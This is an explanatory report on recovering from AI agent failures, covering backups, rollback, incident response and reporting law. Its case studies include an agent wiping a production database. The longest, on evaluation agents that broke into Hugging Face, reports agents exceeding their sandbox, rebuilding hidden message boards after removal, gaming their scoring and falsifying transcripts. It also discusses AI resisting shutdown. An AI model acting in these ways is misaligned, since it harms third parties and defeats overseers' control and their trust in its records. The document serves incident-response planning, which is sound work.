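Compensating actions can fail. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares several recovery systems, including Planarian, which saves local data and records a compensating action for each remote change. Planarian depends on those actions existing and succeeding. If each one succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all three in the travel example succeed 86% of the time. For a job with ten actions, the figure is 60%.

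A different problem arises if the agency requests the refund and the card company's server doesn't answer. If the software tries again, the client may get two refunds, totaling $1,600. The same paper recommends reconciliation, which here means treating the refund as uncertain until the card company's records show whether it went through.

Restoring the checkpoint can also cause the agent to repeat its actions. Its notes now date from 10:00, before it booked anything, so it may book the flight again. If the checkpoint included a single-use approval to spend $800, that approval is valid again too. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, warns that a restore can look correct and still duplicate an effect in the outside world. A system called ACRFence deals with this by logging irreversible effects. After a restore, the agent must either reuse the logged result or start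 an explicitly separate branch of work. This fails if nobody has marked the effect as irreversible.

Designers disagree about who should work out the compensating actions, and when. *POLAR* describes two systems that leave much of the work to language models:

- SagaLLM has a model write the compensating actions while it plans the job, then runs them in reverse if the job fails.
- STRATUS keeps a stack of completed actions, and a separate undo agent reverses them if a measure of severity gets worse.

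*POLAR*'s own system derives a recovery sequence from stored descriptions of how the tools relate to each other. It does this before the action, so the person approving the action can inspect the sequence first. That timing seems best for high-stakes actions, because learning that an action can't be undone is only useful before it is taken. But the system checks the sequence against the current state and doesn't simulate the full state after the action, so a plausible sequence may still fail. A deployer would need to try it on a test account first.

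### How much work a backup can save

Deployers set two targets for their backups. The recovery point is how much recent work they can tolerate losing, measured in time. The recovery time is how long restoring may take.

Suppose a shop backs up its orders every hour, on the hour, and an agent deletes them at 2:50 p.m. The shop loses 50 minutes of orders, or about 33 if it takes 40 an hour. Over many accidents, the average loss would be half an hour. The loss can exceed an hour because copying takes time. If each backup takes ten minutes and the agent deletes the orders at 3:09, the 3:00 copy is unfinished, so staff have to restore the 2:00 copy and the shop loses 69 minutes of orders. Hourly backups therefore can't guarantee a recovery point of one hour.

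The longer a fault goes unnoticed, the more damage it does. If the agent starts entering wrong prices at 11:20 and somebody notices at 2:50, the copies from noon onwards contain wrong prices. The last clean copy is from 11:00, so restoring it loses three hours and 50 minutes of everybody's work. If the shop keeps only its three latest copies, it has no clean one. Some of the faults that Wu documented stayed hidden for weeks, which is a reason to keep some copies for months. If the shop also logs every change, staff can restore the 11:00 copy and then reapply everyone's changes except the agent's.

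To estimate the recovery time, suppose the shop's database holds 200 gigabytes and the system copies 100 megabytes a second, so copying takes 33 minutes. If staff also need 20 minutes to find the right copy and someone with permission to restore it, and 30 minutes to check the result, the shop is closed for 83 minutes. The steps that depend on people can take far longer, as they did for PocketOS.

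### A lost television season and an emptied database

On 14 October 2026, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition due to start on 22 November. Unnamed sources told the paper that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to the server. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) repeats the newspaper's estimate that hundreds of days of work were lost, and treats the role of AI as disputed. Örn's *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (2026) reports that on the day the story broke, the broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" but had no knowledge of any AI involvement.

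TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then told *Aftonbladet* that the cause was human and that no AI agent had "acted independently". *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) noted that this did not rule out AI involvement. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports a later statement that did rule it out, after TV4's investigation found human error and no AI involvement. TV4 ran the investigation itself, but the only evidence against its finding comes from unnamed sources, so human error is the better-supported explanation.

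In both accounts, the edited season could not be restored, and Lindqvist called the failed backup the big problem. The raw footage survived, but the editors have to start again from it, and the premiere has moved to 2027. A working backup would have saved the season whether a person or an agent deleted it. Companies can find a broken backup before they need it by regularly restoring a copy to a spare machine and opening the files.

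An agent did cause the July case, according to the developer who was using it. The accident involved Prisma, a tool for changing the structure of databases. To plan a change, older versions of Prisma replay a project's past changes in a disposable "shadow database", which they wipe at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. Madden (2026), writing for Prisma's maker in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains that entering a real database's address in the shadow database field is enough to erase the real one.

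That happened on 28 July 2026, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*. Claude Opus 5 was repairing a personal project and gave Prisma the address of the live database as the shadow database, so Prisma reset all 22 tables. The developer, who had given the agent access to production, wrote on Reddit that this took less than ten minutes. The losses included nearly 130 entries about software tools, as well as users and reviews, according to the Russian news site SecurityLab. Prisma rebuilt the tables, without their data, from an outdated set of changes. Two tables were missing from that set and were not recreated at all.

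The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content. SecurityLab credits backups and data that had survived elsewhere, but says the backups saved only part of the content. These accounts rely largely on the developer's own posts, and none states exactly how much was permanently lost.

The July case also shows a weakness in sorting actions by name. The command to compare two versions of a database could be destructive, depending on the address the agent supplied, but it sounds as if it only reads data. A simple label would have let the agent run it unsupervised.

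Prisma 8 no longer uses a shadow database. It marks each planned operation as additive, widening, data or destructive, so a deployer's software can hold the destructive ones for a person to review. For databases the company hosts, Madden announces a service that will make a backup immediately before each change. If staff noticed a bad change at once, restoring that backup would lose almost no data. Madden is promoting a product, but concedes that no tool can stop a program with the production credentials from connecting to the database directly.

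### Reversing a model and its memory

Sometimes an update to the agent itself causes the fault, and the deployer wants the previous version back. Restoring the old model may not be enough, because an agent's behaviour can change while its model stays the same. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) lists six parts of an agent's configuration: the model, the prompts and policies, the stored memory, the tools, the logic that coordinates them, and the governance rules.

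Restoring only some of the parts can create a new fault. Suppose an update changes a refund tool to take amounts in cents, and changes the prompt to match. If staff restore the old tool but leave the new prompt, the agent enters a $50 refund as 5,000, and the old tool pays out $5,000. It is safest to save all the parts as one numbered set and restore them together. This takes planning, because staff can change some parts faster than others. OpenAI, for example, could change GPT-4o's system prompt sooner than it could bring back the earlier model.

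The deployer also has to choose which version to return to. Lonkar points out that a series of small updates can hide a decline. If the deployer lets each of ten updates score two points lower on some ability than the one before, the agent can lose 20 points without failing a check. Going back one version would then recover only two points. Lonkar's method compares each new version with a fixed reference version on the abilities that matter most, which also gives the deployer a known version to restore. Lonkar tested the statistics in a simulation, not on a real agent.

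Stored memory is the hardest part to reverse because it remains after the model is replaced. Suppose a faulty version of a shop's agent writes "returns are free for everyone" in its permanent notes on Tuesday. If the shop restores the old model on Wednesday, the agent will still read the note and promise free returns. *Revisable by Design* holds that a deployer can always roll back an agent's knowledge by cutting its context, the text it is working from, back to an earlier point, but this works only within one conversation.

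Deleting the note may not end the problem either, because by Wednesday the agent may have summarised it in a list of store policies, built a returns procedure on it, or passed it to another agent. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, survey research on agents that update their own memory, tools or procedures. They argue that recovery is harder to prove than an attack, because one success shows that an attack works, while a recovery has to cover every place from which the bad information could return.

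A deployer has two main options. The first is to restore the whole memory to Monday's state. This removes the note and everything the agent derived from it, but it also erases whatever the agent correctly learned since, and it doesn't remove copies that other agents hold. The second is to delete only the affected entries, which is possible only if each entry records when the agent wrote it and what it was based on. Restoring everything is probably better for a shop assistant with two days of notes. For an agent with months of useful corrections from its users, recording the time and source of each entry is worth the extra storage.

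Deployers have little evidence of how often either option works. Chen and colleagues collected 683 papers and describe the evidence as sparse, both on repairing derived information and on testing agents after they start learning again. *Always-On Agents* notes that research on agent memory hasn't adopted the recovery points, recovery times and recovery-success rates that database engineers have long used. It proposes planting faults, such as corrupted or outdated entries, and measuring how often recovery succeeds, how much work is lost and what resources recovery uses. A deployer can run a small version of this test by planting a harmless false note, letting the agent work for a few days, rolling the agent back, and checking over the following weeks whether the false information returns.

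## Running the response to an incident

A company that can stop an agent and restore its data still needs people who know when to do so. They have to decide with incomplete information, and they may need other companies to act as well. Many security teams organise this work around SP 800-61, a guide from the US standards agency NIST. The AI Safety Institute summarises the steps in its third revision as preparation, detection and analysis, containment, removal of the cause, recovery, and review. The Institute points out that NIST wrote the guide for conventional information systems, not for models whose behaviour can change while they run.

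The table suggests who could decide at each stage and what makes the decision harder when the faulty part is a model.

| Stage | Who decides | What they need to know | What differs with a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Executives | Which systems and suppliers the company depends on | The system may change after staff write the plan |
| Detection and triage | The person on call | Whether the alarm is real and how bad it could get | The problem may look like an ordinary security incident |
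| Containment | The person on call or an incident lead | How fast the harm is growing and what a stop would interrupt | Staff may be unable to separate the faulty part from the rest |
| Removal of the cause | Engineers, with the developer or supplier | Where the fault came from and where else it exists | Copies and later versions may share the fault |
| Recovery | The system's owner | Whether the fault is gone | A few good runs prove little |
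| Review | Executives and outside investigators | Who knew what, and when | The model may have altered its own records |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 tested each of these stages. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. The agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to pass the evaluation. The staff who had to stop them faced the same decisions as a deployer, although the agents were not a product in public use. The dates below come from the incident reports of OpenAI and Hugging Face.

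| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity. On-call staff trace it to the evaluation and advise that it can continue |
| 4–6 July | The agents overload an internal service. OpenAI takes it offline, revokes their credentials and fixes the flaw they had used |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
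| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by AI agents, without knowing whose they are |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives a new alert at 12:03 UTC and begins stopping the evaluation at 17:37 |
| 20 July | The two companies find that they are investigating the same incident |
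| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research model and its relatives |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. The company uses language models to sort its security alerts, and a combination of signals revealed the attack, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Staff fixed the vulnerabilities the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement.

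OpenAI learned of its role in the attack almost by chance. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) highlights OpenAI's request that Hugging Face cancel some credentials OpenAI's agents had collected. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because the attacker had taken them.

The first public statement was incomplete because Hugging Face was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data. The company disclosed unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models, and advised users to replace their access tokens. Fortune (2026) reported that by late July OpenAI had confirmed that its models had also broken into four accounts on four public services. In August, OpenAI reported that the agents had run code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging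 Face's datasets and had downloaded four private code repositories.

Two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them.

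METR did not assess OpenAI's own investigation or repairs, which were outside the agreed scope. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says it flagged any important removals. The account of how OpenAI responded therefore relies mostly on OpenAI's own statements.

### Preparation and triage

On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's on-call staff knew that agents were using an improvised message board and moving through the network, but they advised against stopping the evaluation. They had detected the activity but misjudged how serious it was. The setting probably made this mistake easier, because when agents are supposed to be practising attacks, staff can explain away almost any suspicious activity as part of the test.

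OpenAI now uses monitoring programs to examine the models' written reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to stop an evaluation automatically when nobody answers the page.

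On 19 July, OpenAI took 5 hours and 34 minutes from the alert to make the first stops. Agents read 956 secrets from one of the company's own stores at 14:43, about halfway through that period. If such a rule had covered this alert, staff would have paused the agents by 13:03, even if the notice and the investigation had each taken the full 30 minutes.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is plausible, but the alert on 27 June came much earlier and changed nothing. The instruction to pause when in doubt therefore looks more valuable than the extra warning.

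A company has to decide in advance who may give that instruction. OpenAI is now spelling out who can pause activity, isolate systems, notify other companies and approve a restart. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early response framework for AI developers, similarly recommended that developers keep control over access to their models and agree in advance with customers that they may restrict or withdraw a model in an emergency. Without that agreement, an emergency stop could take customers who rely on the model by surprise.

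Hugging Face found a gap in its preparation when the commercial language models it tried first refused to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from an attack. Their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator's copy of an attack from a real one. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which it ran on its own computers. It now advises others to choose and check such a model before an incident. Running the model locally also keeps stolen credentials inside the organisation.

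It is hard to judge from this incident whether preparation makes a response faster. By Hugging Face's own estimate, its analysis agents did in hours what would usually take days. OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, but its staff took more than five hours to begin stopping the runs on 19 July. The two companies also faced different problems, since Hugging Face was defending a live service and OpenAI was interpreting odd behaviour in a test.

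Many companies have no written plan. The AI Safety Institute cites a 2024 survey of small and medium-sized Japanese firms in which few had emergency procedures for security incidents. A deployer can test its readiness by sending a realistic alert at three in the morning and timing how long it takes someone to pause the agent.

### Shutting down everything or isolating one part

Once staff take an alarm seriously, they have to choose between stopping the whole system and isolating the part they suspect. The AI Safety Institute argues that they are more likely to stop the whole system when they cannot see what is happening inside it. Staff can disconnect a device or an account in an ordinary computer system, but an AI system's model, data and outside services depend on each other so closely that staff may not know how far a fault extends. For example, if a chatbot's document store contains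 personal data by mistake and nobody can find the files, the company may have to switch off the chatbot.

The Institute's invented factory story only partly supports this. In the bad version, nobody shuts down too much during the incident, because the goods are gone before anyone notices. The managers overreact afterwards, by scaling back their use of AI and returning to manual work. Poor visibility made them lose confidence in the system, which is a real harm but a different one from shutting down too much during an incident.

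In the good version, spotting the instruction hidden in an outside report helps only because another program can block a single shipment. With that control, a factory's staff could hold every unscheduled night shipment until morning without knowing anything about hidden instructions. Fine-grained controls can therefore partly make up for not understanding the cause.

Poor visibility can also lead people to stop too little, a risk the Institute mentions but gives less attention. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem in early July and resumed work. Two days later, the agents had rebuilt their message board in a different way. According to OpenAI's report, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know that the board existed or understand why it mattered, and had isolated only the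 fault they could see.

A rough calculation helps with the choice. If staff let a system run while they investigate, the expected harm is:

**chance that the fault is real × harm per hour × hours of investigation**

Suppose an alarm suggests that an agent that pays suppliers is accepting forged invoices. Staff think there is a 30% chance that the alarm is correct, in which case the company is losing $50,000 an hour, and they need two hours to find out. Stopping all payments costs $2,000 an hour in late fees and idle staff. Stopping only payments to new suppliers costs $200 an hour, and staff are 80% sure that this would catch all the forgeries. For simplicity, assume that it catches none if they are wrong.

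| Choice | Cost of the outage | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the agent run | $0 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Stop payments to new suppliers | $400 | $6,000 | $6,400 |
| Stop all payments | $4,000 | $0 | $4,000 |

The full stop is the best of the three options, even though the alarm is probably false. The partial stop becomes the better choice only when staff are more than 88% sure they have picked the right part. This quantifies the Institute's point, because better visibility would raise their confidence above 80%.

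Staff can also begin with the full stop and then narrow it. If they can confirm in half an hour that only new suppliers are affected, the full stop costs the company $1,000 and the narrower stop costs $300 for the remaining hour and a half, or $1,300 in total. This order seems right whenever a system can stop and restart safely. If stopping the system causes harm, as it would for one that schedules ambulances, this order is wrong unless the calculation includes that harm.

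In this example, stopping is cheaper than continuing whenever the chance of a real fault exceeds 4% ($2,000 divided by $50,000). OpenAI's new rule lets activity continue for up to 30 minutes while staff investigate, which makes sense if nearly all alerts are false or a pause is expensive. If the chance of a real fault were 30%, continuing for that half hour would cost the payments company an expected $7,500, while pausing first would cost $1,000.

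### Removing the cause, restarting and reviewing

Containment gives responders time to remove the cause. Early on 20 July, OpenAI's staff deleted 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages. Later that day they blocked the evaluation from running. These are ordinary steps after a computer intrusion, but they may not be enough when a model is involved.

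OpenAI cleared the first message board in early July, but this did not remove whatever the research model had learned from the messages. That model had trained while the board existed, and its agents set up the new board. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found files left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access. The clean-up therefore had to cover the servers, the model and anything the agents had left behind.

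OpenAI eventually stopped all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it, and moved the affected copies into restricted storage. But on 29 July it found and shut down one more copy, six days after staff had reported that all of these models were shut down. An up-to-date inventory would help with such a search. The AI Safety Institute recommends keeping a machine-readable list of a system's models, datasets and other components, similar to the "software bill of materials" for AI that a G7 working group has outlined.

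The restart on 7 July came a day after the repairs. After the second clean-up, OpenAI became more cautious and began approving each restart separately, with limits on network access and extra monitoring. It did not automatically clear even its lower-risk cybersecurity evaluations to restart. This delays useful safety research, but the July restart had shown that fixing one known flaw is little evidence that agents won't find another.

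Reviewers then have to reconstruct what happened, and a model's own records may be misleading. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. The transcripts were also so long that the researchers delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Investigators can reconstruct events more reliably if they can compare a transcript with logs from other software that the agent could not change.

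### Why each company may say its own part worked

An AI product often combines a developer's model, a supplier's agent software and a deployer's data. In the Institute's factory story, the developer and the supplier each deny that their part was at fault, and both may be right.

| Company | What it can truthfully report | What remains unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model follows instructions as it did in tests | Should it have followed one hidden in a report? |
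| Supplier | The software carried out the command it received | Why did it treat text from a report as a command? |
| Deployer | Staff used the agent as the supplier intended | Why could it ship goods at night without approval? |

Each company tests its own part, but the accident arose from the combination. Missing records make the cause even harder to trace. In another of the Institute's stories, a supplier trains a model further on data from several sources, some of it mislabelled, and the deployer's system starts making bad decisions. The developer says the original model was sound. The supplier kept no record of the extra training, so nobody can prove where the error arose.

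In the meantime, the deployer usually bears the consequences, because its customers are the ones complaining. The Institute illustrates the legal side with a model law on automated contracting from UNCITRAL, the UN's trade-law commission. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the model law attributes an automated system's action to whoever uses the system. It makes an exception for actions that the user could not reasonably have expected, if the other party knew or should have known that the user did not expect them.

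Suppose a shop's AI agent normally orders 100 chairs and one day orders 10,000. The shop could argue that the seller should have seen the mistake. The Institute worries that this defence will weaken as it becomes widely known that AI is unpredictable, because a court may decide that the shop should have expected surprises. Good logs would help the shop show what happened, and a contract could settle beforehand who keeps which records, how quickly they hand them over and who can order a stop.

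The problem arose in the July incident. Modal, a cloud company, told reporters that OpenAI's agents had accessed its systems, according to Fortune. OpenAI's report says the agents had taken over an application that one of Modal's customers was running there, and quotes Modal as saying that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way." Although Modal's own safeguards had worked, the agents still used a computer in its cloud to attack someone else.

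Responsibility for the agents is simpler, because OpenAI both built and ran them. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in San Francisco, accusing it of misleading the public about safety and of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta calls the company a "public nuisance" under state law and wants a judge to order changes and make it give up any profits from those practices.

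OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the state was singling out one company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports and safeguards since July. Hugging Face's chief executive had praised OpenAI's cooperation when the news broke, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta maintains the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The alert of 27 June could help the state show this, since OpenAI's staff knew then that agents were using the network in ways nobody had intended. But the lawsuit alleges that OpenAI knowingly accepted the danger, which is more serious than misjudging a warning.

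### When control is very costly or impossible to regain

OpenAI could end the July incident by shutting down its own computers. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a plan for cases where that is no longer enough because AI systems are operating outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

A response plan is useless if regaining control is impossible. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends making such cases less likely in advance, for example with physical switches that let people shut down power stations, or hardware that refuses commands without a person's cryptographic approval. These measures aim to keep recovery possible, even if the losses are severe.

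In very damaging cases, the right response depends on whether the AI is deliberately resisting its controllers. An accident among fast-moving systems needs circuit breakers that trip automatically and reset quickly, like the trading halts on stock exchanges. An AI that resists needs deliberate escalation by people with the authority to order it. Each approach has three classes of severity.

| Class | If the AI is resisting | If the loss of control is accidental |
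|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, use of other AI against it | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human checkpoints |
| 1 | Shutting down networks and denying access to computing power | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks |
| 2 | Shutting down power and production, accepting catastrophic side effects to prevent something worse | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries |

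Gruetzemacher also says responders must eliminate the threat before they lift the restrictions, because a system that resists them could leave dormant copies behind. OpenAI's restart on 7 July is a small example of what can happen when responders lift restrictions too early.

The proposal is a classification, and nobody has tried its more drastic measures. It leaves out detection and verification, on the grounds that a response should still work when these are unreliable. That reasoning suits an automatic stop that does little harm, but it is much less convincing for Class 2, where cutting off electricity could itself kill large numbers of people. By the same reasoning as in the payments example, if a shutdown would do a tenth as much harm as the disaster it prevents, officials should order it only when they think the disaster is more than 10% likely. They can't estimate that probability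 without some way to verify the threat.

The line between accidental and deliberate loss of control is also uncertain. Gruetzemacher expects accidental cases to end once someone breaks the connection between the systems involved, but accepts that some cases will overlap. OpenAI's agents fell between the two. Their behavior sounds accidental because they were trying to pass a test, not to escape human control, but they built another message board when OpenAI removed theirs. A circuit breaker that resets quickly might have let them build yet another.

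Another untested idea is deterrence. Gruetzemacher suggests that an AI considering a takeover would be less likely to attempt it if society could clearly survive a drastic shutdown. This assumes that the AI would weigh its chances much as a cautious human adversary would. Stronger food supplies and backup power are worth having even if that assumption is wrong, because officials will find it easier to order a shutdown that people can live through. A single company can also take most Class 0 measures. For example, it can trip an automatic kill switch on its own agents and measure how long they take to stop.

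## Reports, restrictions and recalls required by law

A company can pause its own agents without permission. The law determines when it must report an accident to an authority and when the authority can restrict the system. Most of these laws apply either to one kind of product, such as cars or machinery, or to the largest AI models, so they leave some accidents uncovered.

### The EU's AI Act and Machinery Regulation

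Most of the duties in the AI Act concern "high-risk" AI systems, which either are used for a listed purpose, such as hiring, credit scoring or running critical infrastructure, or make certain products safe. The Act calls the developer of a system its "provider".

Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice abnormal behaviour, ignore or reverse their output, and interrupt them with a stop button or similar procedure that brings them to a halt in a safe state. A stop button that makes a humanoid robot fall over would probably not meet the safe-state requirement. Article 14 is close to the ISO/IEC idea of controllability, because overseers must be able to both see the system's state and intervene.

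Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. If deployers have reason to think that normal use may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend use and inform the developer and the authorities.

Article 73 requires the developer to report serious incidents. These include a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of fundamental-rights law. The developer may send an incomplete report first. It must also investigate the incident, and until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause.

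Almost none of these requirements apply yet. A 2026 amendment, part of the Digital Omnibus package, postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems with the listed purposes, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products. Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act, but it covers only high-risk systems, so in practice it cannot apply until the rules that define those systems do.

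Many accidents with software agents will stay outside the Act even then. A coding agent that deletes a car-rental firm's bookings does serious harm to property, but coding is not on the list of high-risk purposes. The developer of the underlying model may still have to report the accident, because since August 2025 Article 55 has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

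The Machinery Regulation applies to machines that companies put on the market from 20 January 2027. An autonomous mobile machine will need a supervisory function that lets a person remotely receive information about the machine, get warnings of dangerous situations, and stop it, restart it or bring it to a safe position. The machine must not operate if this function isn't active. That would rule out a robot that keeps rolling after it loses its radio link, but it would not have helped much in Miami, where the robot couldn't move at all.

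### California, New York and the US crash-reporting order

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier" developers, meaning those that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, which has to explain how they will respond to critical safety incidents. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

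- Somebody steals, alters or gets into a model's weights without permission, and a person dies or is injured.
- A catastrophic risk comes true, which broadly means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

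This threshold is high. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was probably the best-known agent incident of the year, but it injured nobody, so it could qualify only under the last heading. Even then, lawyers could dispute whether a hacking evaluation counts as a test designed to provoke deception.

New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended in 2026 to follow California's law more closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The main difference for incidents is that developers have 72 hours to report them, instead of the 15 days California allows.

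NHTSA's Standing General Order requires the companies it names to report crashes in which an automated driving system was in use during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. Since June 2025, they have had five days to report serious crashes, instead of one.

| Law | Who reports | What triggers the duty | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Art. 73 (in practice from December 2027 or August 2028) | Developer of a high-risk system | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority where it happened |
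| AI Act, Art. 26 (same dates) | Deployer of a high-risk system | Serious incident | Immediately | Developer first, then importer or distributor and the authority |
| AI Act, Art. 55 (in force) | Developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay | EU AI Office |
| Machinery Regulation (from 20 January 2027) | Manufacturer | Machine that presents a risk to health or safety | Immediately | National authorities |
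| SB 53 (in force) | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | California's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police |
| RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developer | Safety incident | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| NHTSA crash order (in force) | Companies named in the order | Crash with, for example, a death, a hospital trip, an airbag deployment or a pedestrian hit | 5 days; lesser crashes monthly | NHTSA |
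| US recall rules (in force) | Vehicle or equipment manufacturer | Its own decision that a safety defect exists | 5 working days | NHTSA |

The AI Act's reporting deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of the incident, whereas the deadline under the recall rules runs from when the manufacturer decides that a defect exists. A slow internal review therefore delays a recall report without causing the manufacturer to miss the deadline.

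### One accident with a delivery robot

Suppose a pavement delivery robot in San Diego loses its radio link, rolls across a junction and knocks down a pedestrian, who breaks a hip. A small company built the robot and a restaurant chain runs it.

NHTSA's crash order probably doesn't apply. The agency regulates motor vehicles, which US law defines as vehicles made mainly for public streets, roads and highways, and this robot was made for pavements. The recall rules don't apply either, for the same reason. A small driverless van delivering the same pizza by road would fall under both, and its maker, if named in the order, would have five days to report the crash.

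SB 53 covers bodily injury from a loss of control only when the model is a frontier model, and training a pavement robot's navigation software takes far fewer operations than the threshold of 10²⁶. New York's law has a similar threshold and wouldn't apply to an accident in California anyway. Workplace-safety law would require a report if the robot had put one of the restaurant's employees in hospital, but the pedestrian isn't an employee.

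So a serious injury in a public place may trigger none of the reporting duties in the table. The pedestrian can still sue, and the city's permit for the robots may require accident reports. If it doesn't, the maker of an identical robot in another city may never hear about the fault.

If the same accident happened in an EU city next March, the Machinery Regulation would apply, assuming that the robot counts as machinery and was new to the market. The manufacturer would have to inform the authorities immediately if it concluded that the robot presents a risk, but it might not report the accident if it decided that the lost link was a one-off. The AI Act's clearer rule would not yet apply. Under that rule, the injury itself requires a report, due within 15 days of the developer hearing about the accident, or within 10 days if the pedestrian died. Even after 2028, the rule may not cover the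 robot, because the 2026 amendment leaves AI in machinery mainly to the Machinery Regulation.

### How an authority limits a system already in use

Permits are the most flexible legal tool. A robotaxi company in California needs permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test and run driverless cars. The DMV can set conditions on where, when and how the cars drive, tighten those conditions later, or suspend a permit, which takes the driverless service off the road.

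NHTSA does not issue such permits. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the agency intervenes afterwards, mostly through recalls. A recall is a formal correction of a safety defect in products already in use. For a driverless fleet it is usually a software update, and the cars may stay in service throughout. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must by law report and repair it, although companies tend to call these recalls voluntary. If a manufacturer refuses, NHTSA can investigate and order the recall.

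A company can file a recall after it has fixed the problem or before it has a permanent fix. When Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025 for driving on while a school bus still had its lights flashing, every affected car already had the new software, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In a 2026 recall over flooded roads, NHTSA recorded that Waymo had no permanent remedy yet and had instead tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps. Such a recall works much like a permit condition, except that the company chooses the limits.

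Under the AI Act, national authorities will be able to order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system that presents a risk. Software agents in the United States mostly don't need a permit, so a state has none to restrict. California, for example, had to go to court to seek changes at OpenAI.

### Waymo's freeway recalls of 2026

Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes involved nearly all of these instruments within eight months.

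| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter planned construction zones |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it finds the causes |
| 8 June | Its safety board decides on a recall of 3,871 vehicles |
| 16–29 June | The cars receive new software |
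| 1 October–6 November | Cars enter closed freeway lanes in eight more incidents |
| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes that cones mark as closed |
| About 10 November | A car tries to pass police who are slowing traffic on Interstate 280 |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from all its freeways |
| 17 November | The restriction becomes public, and Waymo says it has paused freeway driving elsewhere too |
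| 19 November | Waymo files two more recalls, covering 4,488 vehicles |

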